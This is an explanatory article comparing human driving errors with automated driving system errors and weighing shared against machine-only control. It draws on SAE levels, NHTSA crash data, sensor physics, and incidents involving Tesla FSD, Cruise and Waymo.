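# Errors by human drivers and automated driving systems, and who should control the car

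## What does it mean for a person and a machine to share control of a car?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey, and a few can drive with nobody at the wheel. People and machines both make driving errors, and how often each errs depends on the weather, the road and the traffic. Many researchers conclude that the two should share control, or that control should pass to whichever is more likely to cope.

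Sharing control is appealing because a person and a machine can each be the better driver in different situations. In an imaginary drive, a commuter on a motorway before dawn meets fog. She is going too fast to stop within the distance she can see, and a truck has stalled in her lane. The car's radar detects the truck before she can see it. Half an hour later the air is clear and the machine is driving. Around a bend, a trailer has spilled a load of mattresses, and a police officer on foot is waving traffic across a solid line onto the hard shoulder. The commuter understands the scene immediately, but the car's software treats the line as a boundary and the officer as a pedestrian, so the car creeps forward in the blocked lane.

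### The driving task and the levels

Engineers use "driving" to mean something narrower than making a journey. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides driving into operational and tactical functions. Operational functions control the car's motion from moment to moment, through small corrections of steering, braking and acceleration and through emergency reactions. Tactical functions cover perceiving the surroundings and choosing manoeuvres, including decisions about whether to overtake, when to signal and how fast to go. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) explicitly excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task. At the spilled load, the machine's operational functions work properly, but its tactical functions fail.

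SAE International, the engineers' standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use, so one car can run at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on the next. The levels describe the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, regardless of what either actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking is outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

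At Level 2 (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules for such systems, leaves the driver responsible at all times. Carmakers must monitor the driver's hands or eyes, but according to the regulation, this cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

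Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems in the strict sense. Within set conditions, the system does the whole driving task and the person may stop watching. Level 3, conditional automation, still needs a human who will drive when asked. Level 4, driverless operation, needs no human as a fallback, and robotaxis work this way. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by why a person might have to drive. On some trips, as at Level 3, the person must drive when prompted to keep the trip safe. On others, the person must drive when prompted, but only to reach the destination. This can happen in a Level 4 car when the route goes beyond the conditions the system can handle.

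The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain. They are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the maker designed the system, and they can be very narrow. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the German Level 3 systems worked until recently only in good weather, on approved motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz has since raised its limit to 95 km/h. Contrary to the first half of the story, a system of that kind would not have been driving in the commuter's fog. Level 3 cars are also scarce. BMW is dropping its system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models, because the systems are expensive, do little for the customer and sell poorly.

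When a Level 3 system nears the edge of its domain, or a part fails, it issues a takeover request, a signal asking the human to resume driving. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade body, gives the example of a snowstorm. The person may look away from the road but must stay receptive to the signal and respond in good time, according to the SAE role table reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. The arrangement exists because a Level 3 system, as SAE International noted in 2016, can perform the entire driving task inside its domain and still be unable to handle every failure or exit from it.

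### Where the car stops if nobody takes over

If the commuter is asleep when the request sounds, the car should reach a minimal risk condition by itself. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines the term as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE's usage also covers a stop that a human driver brings about. Stopping on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on clearly qualifies, but a stop in a live traffic lane is harder to classify.

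An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best the machine can manage with its own faults, from the expected condition, which is what a working system could reach in the same car on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane is the best any driver could do. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car could still roll to the shoulder, and the machine stops in the lane only because it can't detect whether the way is clear. Stopping there may be its best remaining option, but the machine has still failed because it did not reach the expected condition.

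The distinction matters because if any stop counted, every car that reliably stops somewhere would be Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. UNECE requires even Level 2 systems to stop the car when the driver ignores the warnings, so stopping is weak evidence of a car's level. On the Stanford account, reaching the proper stop is the person's job at Level 3 and the system's at Level 4. A year earlier, SAE and the International Organization for Standardization had revised their own wording on this boundary, as SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) reported.

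Regulators are still debating where an automated car should stop when it can no longer drive itself and no one takes over. The UN calls the end state a "mitigated risk condition", and its draft guidance accepts a stop in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes that systems with and without a human fallback should both aim for a safe location when they leave their domain. China's mandatory standard of July 2026 goes further, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it. If the user of a Level 3 car does not respond, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim for the roadside, though it may stop in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Apart from the takeover request, a car that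 meets this rule is close to Level 4.

### Four ways to divide the work

"Shared control" can mean any arrangement in which both the person and the machine may drive or, more narrowly, one in which both act on the controls at the same time. The broad sense covers at least four arrangements.

Under supervision, which is Level 2, the machine acts and the person watches, ready to correct it. This works for the spilled load if the commuter is paying attention, but it works badly in the fog because she can't see well enough to check what the machine is doing.

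Under traded control, the person and the machine take turns driving, as at Level 3. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that an automated driving system should give up control gradually as the person takes over, and should be allowed to take it back if the car is not under safe control. The person and the system would therefore drive together briefly during the handover. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal among the amendments under discussion for the UN rules.

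Joint driving can also be the permanent arrangement, which is shared control in the narrow sense. A review by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, gives the simplest formula for it:

u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

Here u is the command that reaches the car, u_h is the human's input, u_c is the computer's, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the person drives alone and at λ = 0 the machine does. Traded control is then the special case in which λ only ever takes those two values. In some designs both parties turn the same steering wheel and the driver can feel the machine's push. In others the wheel has no mechanical link to the tyres, and software mixes the two inputs. (The terms are slippery: when Wang and colleagues report the older definitions of "traded" and "shared" control by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, they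 attach each name to the other's definition.)

The last arrangement adds a third party. This may be a delegation manager, an algorithm that decides from moment to moment whether the human or the machine drives, or it may be a person in a distant office. A British paper of October 2026, again summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, the helper supplies information while the system goes on driving. For example, the helper might check the camera pictures and confirm that the car may cross the solid line. In remote driving, the helper performs the driving task. A car with no driver aboard may therefore still depend on a human's judgement. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued guidance on remote assistants that covers their training, assessment and well-being, and the design of their screens (AVSC, 2026).

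### The argument for sharing

The usual case for any of these arrangements is short. People make errors at the wheel, automated systems still have wide limits in decision-making and in awareness of what is around them, and so the two should work together. Wang and colleagues argue in this way for joint driving, and Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, start from errors on both sides to argue for a delegation manager. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

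1. Human drivers fail in some conditions.
2. Automated driving systems fail in some conditions.
3. These conditions differ, so that one party would often succeed where the other fails.
4. Someone, or some device, can tell in time which condition holds.
5. Passing control costs less than it saves.

Writers usually cite the human and machine failures and then move on to the design. The conclusion depends on all five, as some invented figures show.

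Suppose a thousand commuters make the drive described above. If people drive throughout, six crash in the fog and one at the spilled load. If the machine drives throughout, one crashes in the fog and six at the spilled load. Either way, seven crash. If the better driver has control on each stretch, two crash, so sharing control could prevent five crashes.

If the machine improves so that it crashes only once at the spilled load, it has two crashes in total when it drives alone. Switching between drivers can't lower that number, even though both still make errors and people still fail mainly in fog. Sharing control therefore helps only when the errors are complementary, meaning that they fall in different conditions, and the difference is large enough that the better driver changes along the way.

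If the choice of driver in the original figures is right only four times in five on each stretch, the expected number of crashes is four, and sharing control prevents three instead of five. If the choice is no better than a coin toss, the expected number is seven again and sharing prevents none. Timing matters as much as accuracy. A correct decision about the police officer is useless if it comes when the car is already among the mattresses. It is also unclear who should make the decision, since a driver who misreads a scene may not realise it, and a machine that misclassifies one may not detect anything unusual.

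Handovers can themselves cause crashes. If the choice of driver is right four times in five, sharing control does net harm once handovers cause more than three crashes per thousand drives. That count should include crashes caused by any loss of attention or skill in a person who has had little to do for the past half hour. Joint driving is partly an attempt to avoid these crashes by keeping both the person and the machine involved throughout, though somebody must still use judgement to set λ.

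### The case for a machine that drives alone

The rival position accepts that machines make errors but denies that a human fallback is the remedy. If a system can do the whole driving task within its domain and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the domain's limits, a person never has to take over at speed, and nobody has to judge from moment to moment who should drive. The person in the seat may also be a poor fallback, because she has not been driving and is asked to take over just when the situation has become difficult. On this view, the effort that goes into improving takeover requests would do more good if it went into improving the machine and its ability to stop safely.

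In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The framework covers both systems that need a fallback user and systems that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. It has two parts, a technical regulation for countries to write into their own law and UN Regulation No. 185 for type approval. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated it at the end of July with six months for objections.

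Both require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note. That test compares the machine with a person, whereas an advocate of shared control would rather compare it with a person and machine driving together. In the invented figures above, the original machine and the human driver each have seven crashes, while an ideal pairing would have two. A defender of the lone machine can answer that the ideal pairing does not exist, and that a real one would have more crashes because of its misjudgements and handovers.

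A machine that drives alone can leave its passenger stranded. If the commuter's car won't enter the fog, or stops short of the mattresses and waits for help, a passenger who still wants to get to work will have to drive. But the handover can happen while the car is stopped. The European Commission's rules for automated valet parking already work this way. In normal use, the system may start and finish only in a parking space or a designated transition area, and it stops the car before it switches off. Someone who thinks the machine should drive alone can accept human driving on these terms, because nobody has to take over a moving car.

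The two camps also disagree less about the long run than they seem to. Wang and colleagues describe partly automated cars as a compromise before full autonomy, so part of the disagreement is about whether the machine is good enough yet, and on which roads.

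## When and why do human drivers make errors?

The argument for sharing control assumes that people fail in some conditions. Its best-known support is a figure of 94% from a careful US government survey. People often quote this as the share of crashes that human error causes, but it measures something narrower than cause.

### The survey behind the 94% figure

Congress authorised the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey in 2005 because existing crash databases did not record the reasons for the events leading up to a crash. Investigators from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, monitored police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone cleared the wreckage, and interviewed drivers while memories were fresh. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a crash qualified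 only if dispatchers had sent an ambulance and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The final sample, from July 2005 to December 2007, included 5,470 crashes and represented about 2.2 million nationwide. It excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when tired and drunk drivers are probably most common.

For each crash, the investigators reconstructed a chain of events. They noted what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as going straight, and identified the critical event that made the collision unavoidable, such as running off the edge of the road. They normally chose one "critical reason" per crash, which was the immediate reason for the critical event. They also listed other factors that were present, such as a wet road or a tired driver, without judging whether these had contributed.

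NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) assigns the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points). Vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons account for about 2% each. The table breaks down the drivers' share by type of error, using figures from the 2008 report, whose totals differ from the 2015 totals by up to one percentage point.

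| Type of error | Share of driver-related reasons | Most frequent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Failing to look, or looking without seeing (20.3%); distraction inside the car (10.7%) |
| Decision | 33% | Too fast for the conditions (8.4%); too fast for a curve (4.9%); false assumption about another road user (4.5%) |
| Performance | 11% | Overcorrecting (4.9%); poor control of direction (4.7%) |
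| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep (3.2%); heart attack or other physical impairment (2.4%) |
| Other | 8% | |

Three of the survey's cases show how much the share of crashes attributed to drivers depends on how investigators code the critical reason. On a rainy afternoon, a woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan on a curving highway, lost control and hit a concrete wall. Her rear tyres had less than a millimetre of tread. The investigators listed the tyres and the rain as factors, but gave the critical reason as driving too fast for heavy rain. In another case, a driver turned left at night across the path of a car that she could not see properly because of headlight glare. The investigators again assigned the critical reason to the driver, for misjudging the gap. In the third, a driver went straight through a junction because leaves and branches completely covered the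 stop sign, and the investigators assigned the critical reason to the road. The drivers in the last two cases could not properly see something they needed to see, but only the glare crash is part of the 94%. NHTSA concedes that the choice of a single reason "can be subjective".

Road and vehicle problems are more common in the list of other factors. About 16% of the vehicles had at least one road-related factor, usually a wet or slippery surface, and about 7% had a defect.

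### What the 94% figure does not measure

In its 2015 fact sheet, NHTSA describes the critical reason as often the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash, and warns readers not to interpret it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. Many people ignore this warning. For example, a citizen wrote to Maine's legislature to argue that vehicle inspections do not improve safety, submitting the fact sheet and stating that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. The survey can't support his argument, because its investigators did not inspect vehicles in detail and caught mostly faults that were visible from outside, such as bald tyres.

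Road-safety campaigners object for a different reason. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network, which campaigns to end traffic deaths, called the figure a myth that keeps communities from adopting effective policies and street designs. She is right that a better road would often have prevented a driver's error or made it harmless. But the survey offers only modest evidence about design. Investigators recorded road geometry as a factor for 1% of vehicles and blocked views for 2%. They were unlikely to list a wide, straight street that encourages speeding, because it doesn't look defective at the scene.

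The 94% figure also doesn't measure the share of crashes that a machine would prevent. When people drive every car, the last failure before a crash will nearly always be a person's, however well people drive. If machines drove every car and investigators used the same method, they would attribute most critical reasons to machines.

A machine would also have to avoid the particular error. Suppose it never failed to notice anything and never fell asleep or ill, but otherwise drove as people do. It would remove the recognition and non-performance errors, which account for 48% of the crashes assigned to drivers (94% of the total), or about 45% of all crashes. That is an upper limit, because some of those crashes would have happened anyway for another reason and the machine would add errors of its own. To prevent more, it would have to choose speeds and judge gaps better than people do.

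### What cameras recorded before 905 crashes

Investigators who arrive after a crash depend on what drivers remember and admit. Naturalistic studies avoid this by using cameras and sensors in people's own cars to record months of everyday driving. In *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (2016), Dingus, Guo and colleagues used the largest such dataset in the United States, collected between 2011 and 2013, to analyse the seconds before 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage.

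Unlike the government survey, the recordings also cover driving that did not end in a crash. Dingus and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each behaviour raised the crash risk above that of "model driving", in which the driver was sober, alert and attentive. This baseline is stricter than average driving and closer to the "competent and careful" human driver that the new UN rules take as the standard for automated systems.

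Dingus and colleagues found that distraction doubled the risk of a crash and was present in 68.3% of the crashes they studied. They defined distraction broadly, to include using a phone, adjusting the radio, talking to passengers and looking at things outside that were unrelated to driving. By that definition, drivers were distracted more than half the time.

Since distraction is so common, it would appear in many crashes even if it did no harm. A rough calculation separates the two effects. If drivers are distracted for a share p of the time, and distraction multiplies the risk by r, then:

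share of crashes with distraction present = p·r / (1 + p·(r − 1))

share of crashes due to distraction = p·(r − 1) / (1 + p·(r − 1))

If drivers are distracted half the time (p = 0.5) and distraction doubles the risk of a crash (r = 2), distraction is present in 67% of crashes, close to the measured 68.3%. But it accounts for only 33% of crashes, because half of the crashes involving distraction would have happened anyway. The 33% is correct only if the distraction itself creates the extra risk, and people who text at the wheel may take other risks too.

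Driving well above the speed limit raised the risk of a crash about thirteenfold, according to *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), a release from Virginia Tech, where Dingus works. By the same formula, a behaviour that raises the risk this much would account for as many crashes as distraction does if it filled only about 4% of driving time. Sudden or improper braking, unfamiliarity with the car or the road, and strong emotion also raised the risk. The researchers single out emotion in their plain-language account, *Distractions and emotions key factors in vehicle collisions*, published by TheScienceBreaker.

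Supposed dangers such as applying makeup and following too closely were rare or absent in the 905 crashes. This may only mean that the drivers in the study seldom did these things, or seldom did them in risky situations.

### How seeing, deciding and acting fail

Most of these errors come down to the distance that a driver needs to stop, compared with the distance at which she notices the hazard. The stopping distance is

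d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the time before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Take a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. These are round numbers for illustration. The car travels 45 metres before it begins to slow and another 64 metres while braking, or 109 metres in all.

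Fog shortens the distance at which a driver can see a hazard, but not the distance the car needs to stop. If the commuter in the imaginary drive can see 60 metres, she can stop in time only if she is driving at about 73 km/h or less. At 108 km/h, she would hit the stalled truck at about 95 km/h. Her error is her choice of speed, and investigators would probably code it that way. In the government survey, fog, rain or snow was the critical reason in only 11 of the sampled crashes, while driving too fast for the conditions was the critical reason in 348.

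Darkness has a similar effect to fog, because drivers can see only as far as their headlights reach. Oncoming headlights can also dazzle them. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, about 19,300 of them between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). Poor visibility explains only part of that. Drivers are more often drunk or tired at night, and seat belts matter too. In 2024, 56% of the car and light-truck occupants who died at night wore no belt, compared with 41% of those who died by day.

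A distracted driver may miss a hazard that is in clear view. At 108 km/h, a two-second glance at a phone adds 60 metres before braking can begin, which is as far as the driver could see in the fog. About 18% of drivers in the survey were doing something else inside the car just before the crash, and most of them were talking to a passenger or on a phone. Drivers can also miss hazards while watching the road, and the largest single entry in the survey's table includes drivers who looked but did not see.

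Alcohol impairs seeing, deciding and acting at the same time. According to *Novel semi-quantitative risk model based on AHP*, an analysis of US driving risks, it slows reactions and makes it harder to estimate distances or respond to changes in light and movement. It can also give the driver false confidence, which can add more to the stopping distance than slow reactions do. In the stopping-distance formula, reacting half a second later at 108 km/h adds 15 metres. If false confidence leads the driver to go at 130 km/h instead, that adds 38 metres even with normal reactions, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. False confidence also matters for shared control, since a drunk driver is badly placed to decide that the machine should drive.

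Fatigue affects a driver's control of the car even before the driver falls asleep. In the survey, 23% of crash-involved drivers whom investigators judged to be fatigued made at least one performance error, such as overcorrecting a skid, compared with 11% of those who were not fatigued. Because the comparison includes only drivers who crashed, it shows that tired drivers crash in a different way, but not how much more often they crash. The investigators could not determine whether the driver was fatigued in 28% of cases.

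Cameras detect drowsiness better, but not perfectly. *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used video of the same 905 crashes to measure how much of the time the drivers' eyes were closed in the minutes before impact. It excluded 204 crashes, nearly a quarter, mainly because glare, dark glasses or poor pictures hid the eyes. A car that monitors its driver for drowsiness has the same difficulty, and must detect the drowsiness before a crash happens.

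Bad weather is a factor in fewer crashes than the fog example suggests. About 74% of the crashes in the government survey happened in clear weather and 71% in daylight. Most driving also happens in those conditions, so these figures are not evidence that clear days are dangerous. But they do limit the share of crashes that switching to the automated system in fog or heavy rain could prevent. Most human errors occur when nothing about the road would prompt a switch, so the system would have to detect the driver's state to catch them.

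### Deaths on US roads and their main factors

In 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown, 39,254 people died in US traffic crashes, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver (at or above 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood) accounted for 30% of the deaths, and crashes with a speeding driver accounted for 29%. These shares overlap because many drivers were both impaired and speeding. Distraction was a factor in 8.2% of deaths and drowsiness in 1.6%.

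Deaths have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, the second-lowest rate since NHTSA's records began in 1975. Speeding-related deaths fell faster than the total, by 11%, to 10,035. NHTSA has not yet published alcohol figures for 2025 because blood test results are slow to reach its database. In November, the motoring journalist Brian Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, and that the rate was 1.02.

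The 8.2% figure for distraction is far below the 68.3% that Dingus and colleagues saw on video. This is partly because the official figure counts deaths, while the video study counted mostly less serious crashes and defined distraction far more broadly. But much of the gap must reflect what the police can find out. A blood test can detect alcohol, but no test shows afterwards that a driver was looking at the radio, and the driver may be dead or unwilling to admit it. In 2024, only 5% of drivers in fatal crashes were reported as distracted, according to NHTSA. The drowsiness figure is probably too low for the same reason. In the government survey, investigators who interviewed drivers at the scene judged about 7% of them to be fatigued, even though the investigators never worked between midnight and 6 a.m.

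Drunk and reckless drivers do not cause all fatal crashes. Based on NHTSA's counts for 2024, about 32% of the car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes were speeding, alcohol-impaired or both. The other 68% were not recorded as either. Some of them made an ordinary mistake, and others were in crashes caused by someone else's mistake.

### Many errors, but few per mile

All these crashes have to be set against exposure, the amount of driving over which they occur. Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, and police recorded 6.18 million crashes. The rates are therefore:

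- one police-reported crash for every 533,000 miles
- one crash with an injury or death for every 1.9 million miles
- one fatal crash for every 91 million miles

The average vehicle travels about 10,600 miles a year, based on mileage and registrations in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. If each crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, as in the government survey, the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 27 years.

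The first rate understates how often people hit things, because minor crashes often go unreported. The fatal rate includes drunk drivers and motorcyclists as well as sober people in cars. Motorcyclists die at a rate of 28 per 100 million miles, against about 1 for people in passenger cars. A sober, attentive car driver is safer than the national average, perhaps by a wide margin, so a machine that only matched the average would be a poor replacement for that driver.

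Crash rates are also surprisingly low, given how people behave at the wheel. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one police-recorded crash per 533,000 miles is one in nearly 18,000 hours of driving. If drivers are distracted for half of that time, they spend about 9,000 hours distracted for each recorded crash. Some of those hours are harmless because the road is empty, and in others the driver looks up in time or another driver makes room.

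Researchers have filmed some of these recoveries. *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from 100 instrumented cars to study near-crashes together with crashes. A near-crash usually contains an error and a successful correction, often within a second or two. Crash databases include the error only when the correction fails.

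Such databases contain even less information about the situations that people handle without incident. Drivers constantly use cues such as a glance, a drifting wheel or a child near the kerb to predict what others will do. A false assumption about another road user was the critical reason in only 4.5% of the driver-related crashes in the survey, but nobody counted how many such predictions were right. When the commuter reaches the spilled load, she understands the police officer's wave and moves onto the hard shoulder, and nobody records it. A machine that took over her driving would have to handle such situations as well as avoid her errors.

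## When and why do automated driving systems make errors?

An automated driving system works in five steps, which it repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings. Recognition software identifies what the measurements represent, such as a truck, a lane line or a child. Prediction software estimates where each road user will go next. Planning software chooses a path and a speed. Finally, the action step turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

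An error at one step usually carries through to the later steps. At the spilled load in the imaginary drive, the sensors may measure the police officer perfectly, but if the recognition software labels the officer as a pedestrian, even an excellent planner will produce the wrong plan. Small error rates also add up. If each of the five steps succeeded in 999 of 1,000 difficult situations and nothing caught the mistakes, the system would fail in about five of every 1,000. In some newer systems, a single neural network performs most of the steps, which makes it harder to tell where a failure began.

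### Sensing: fog, rain, snow and low sun

Robotaxis typically combine cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record light and colour. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure distance and speed. Lidar sends out laser pulses and uses their reflections to build a detailed three-dimensional picture.

Fog droplets scatter light, which harms cameras and lidar. Meteorologists commonly define visibility, V, as the distance at which an object keeps only 5% of its contrast. It follows that, compared with clear air:

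contrast left at distance d ≈ e^(−3d/V)

lidar echo left at distance d ≈ e^(−6d/V)

The lidar exponent is twice as large because the pulse travels to the object and back. In the commuter's fog, where V is 60 metres, a truck 30 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast but returns only 5% of the usual lidar echo. At 60 metres, the figures are 5% and 0.25%. A sensitive lidar may still detect an echo this weak, but fog droplets also reflect light, and these false echoes can look like an obstacle.

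Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so fog barely affects them. The radar in the imaginary car therefore detects the stalled truck before the commuter can see it. But radar gives a coarse picture, and software can struggle to tell a stationary truck from a sign or a bridge.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weak echoes, plus false ones from droplets | Little effect |
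| Heavy rain | Drops and spray blur the picture | Rain scatters the pulses | Some loss of range and some false echoes |
| Snow | Snow hides lane markings | Flakes return false echoes | Little effect until wet snow coats the sensor |
| Low sun | Parts of the picture wash out | Some added noise | No effect |
| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Part of the view disappears | Part of the view disappears | Weaker signal |

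A car can correct some of these problems itself. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure settings with some bright light. Fog and airborne dust are harder to deal with because they lie between the car and the hazard. If a car has several kinds of sensor, a disagreement between them can at least reveal the problem. For example, the radar might detect a truck that the camera misses, a check that isn't available in a car with only cameras.

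### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies only on cameras. Despite its name, it is partial automation, so the driver must supervise it at all times. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA suspects that this software does not work properly. In March 2026 it moved its investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, when a Model Y with FSD engaged struck a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com.

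In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect that conditions such as glare had impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A competent driver would have slowed down until she could stop within the distance she could see. People often fail to do this, and glare blinds them too, as in the left-turn crash in the government survey. But a person dazzled by the sun usually knows she can't see. FSD often had no signal that its visibility was poor, so it kept driving.

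The drivers of these cars were supposed to take over when FSD failed, but in its July letter, NHTSA suggests that they may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. It is unclear how common such failures are. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more recent incidents. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear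 air, fog, smoke and glare. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

### Recognition: the Cruise crash

Even with a clear view, the software can misread what the sensors record. After a video appeared to show a Waymo robotaxi running a red light in Dallas, the company said that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas*. A person who can't make out a dim signal can often infer its colour from how other traffic moves.

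A recognition error did far more harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb, dragging the pedestrian, who survived (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). In a recall that November, Cruise explained that its software had registered a collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact.

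A competent human driver would almost certainly have kept the car still, because a driver who has just seen someone fall in front of the car, and can no longer see them, will suspect that the person is underneath.

The car pulled over to the roadside, which regulators generally prefer to stopping in a live lane. Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the car had misidentified what had happened. The case therefore weakens the argument that a machine driving alone can always fall back on a safe stop, because the system must first recognise its situation, which may be difficult after a crash. The case also shows how much outsiders depend on companies for evidence. According to Zipper, California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

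### Prediction: the school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in the rest of the United States, must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars recognised such buses and slowed or stopped, but some then drove on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus and moved it to clear the path. A competent human would have stayed put, because the flashing lights require drivers to wait even if the bus is about to pull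 out.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. But in one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report.

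The violations continued. On 20 November, three days after Waymo finished the update, Austin's school district (Austin ISD, 2025) demanded that the company keep its cars off the road when pupils travel. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall.

One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A remote helper gave the wrong answer when the car sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,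 so comparing the car with a competent driver sets a stricter standard here than comparing it with a typical one.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if most of the violations happened between November and March. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and police action, so a period without citations may still include violations.

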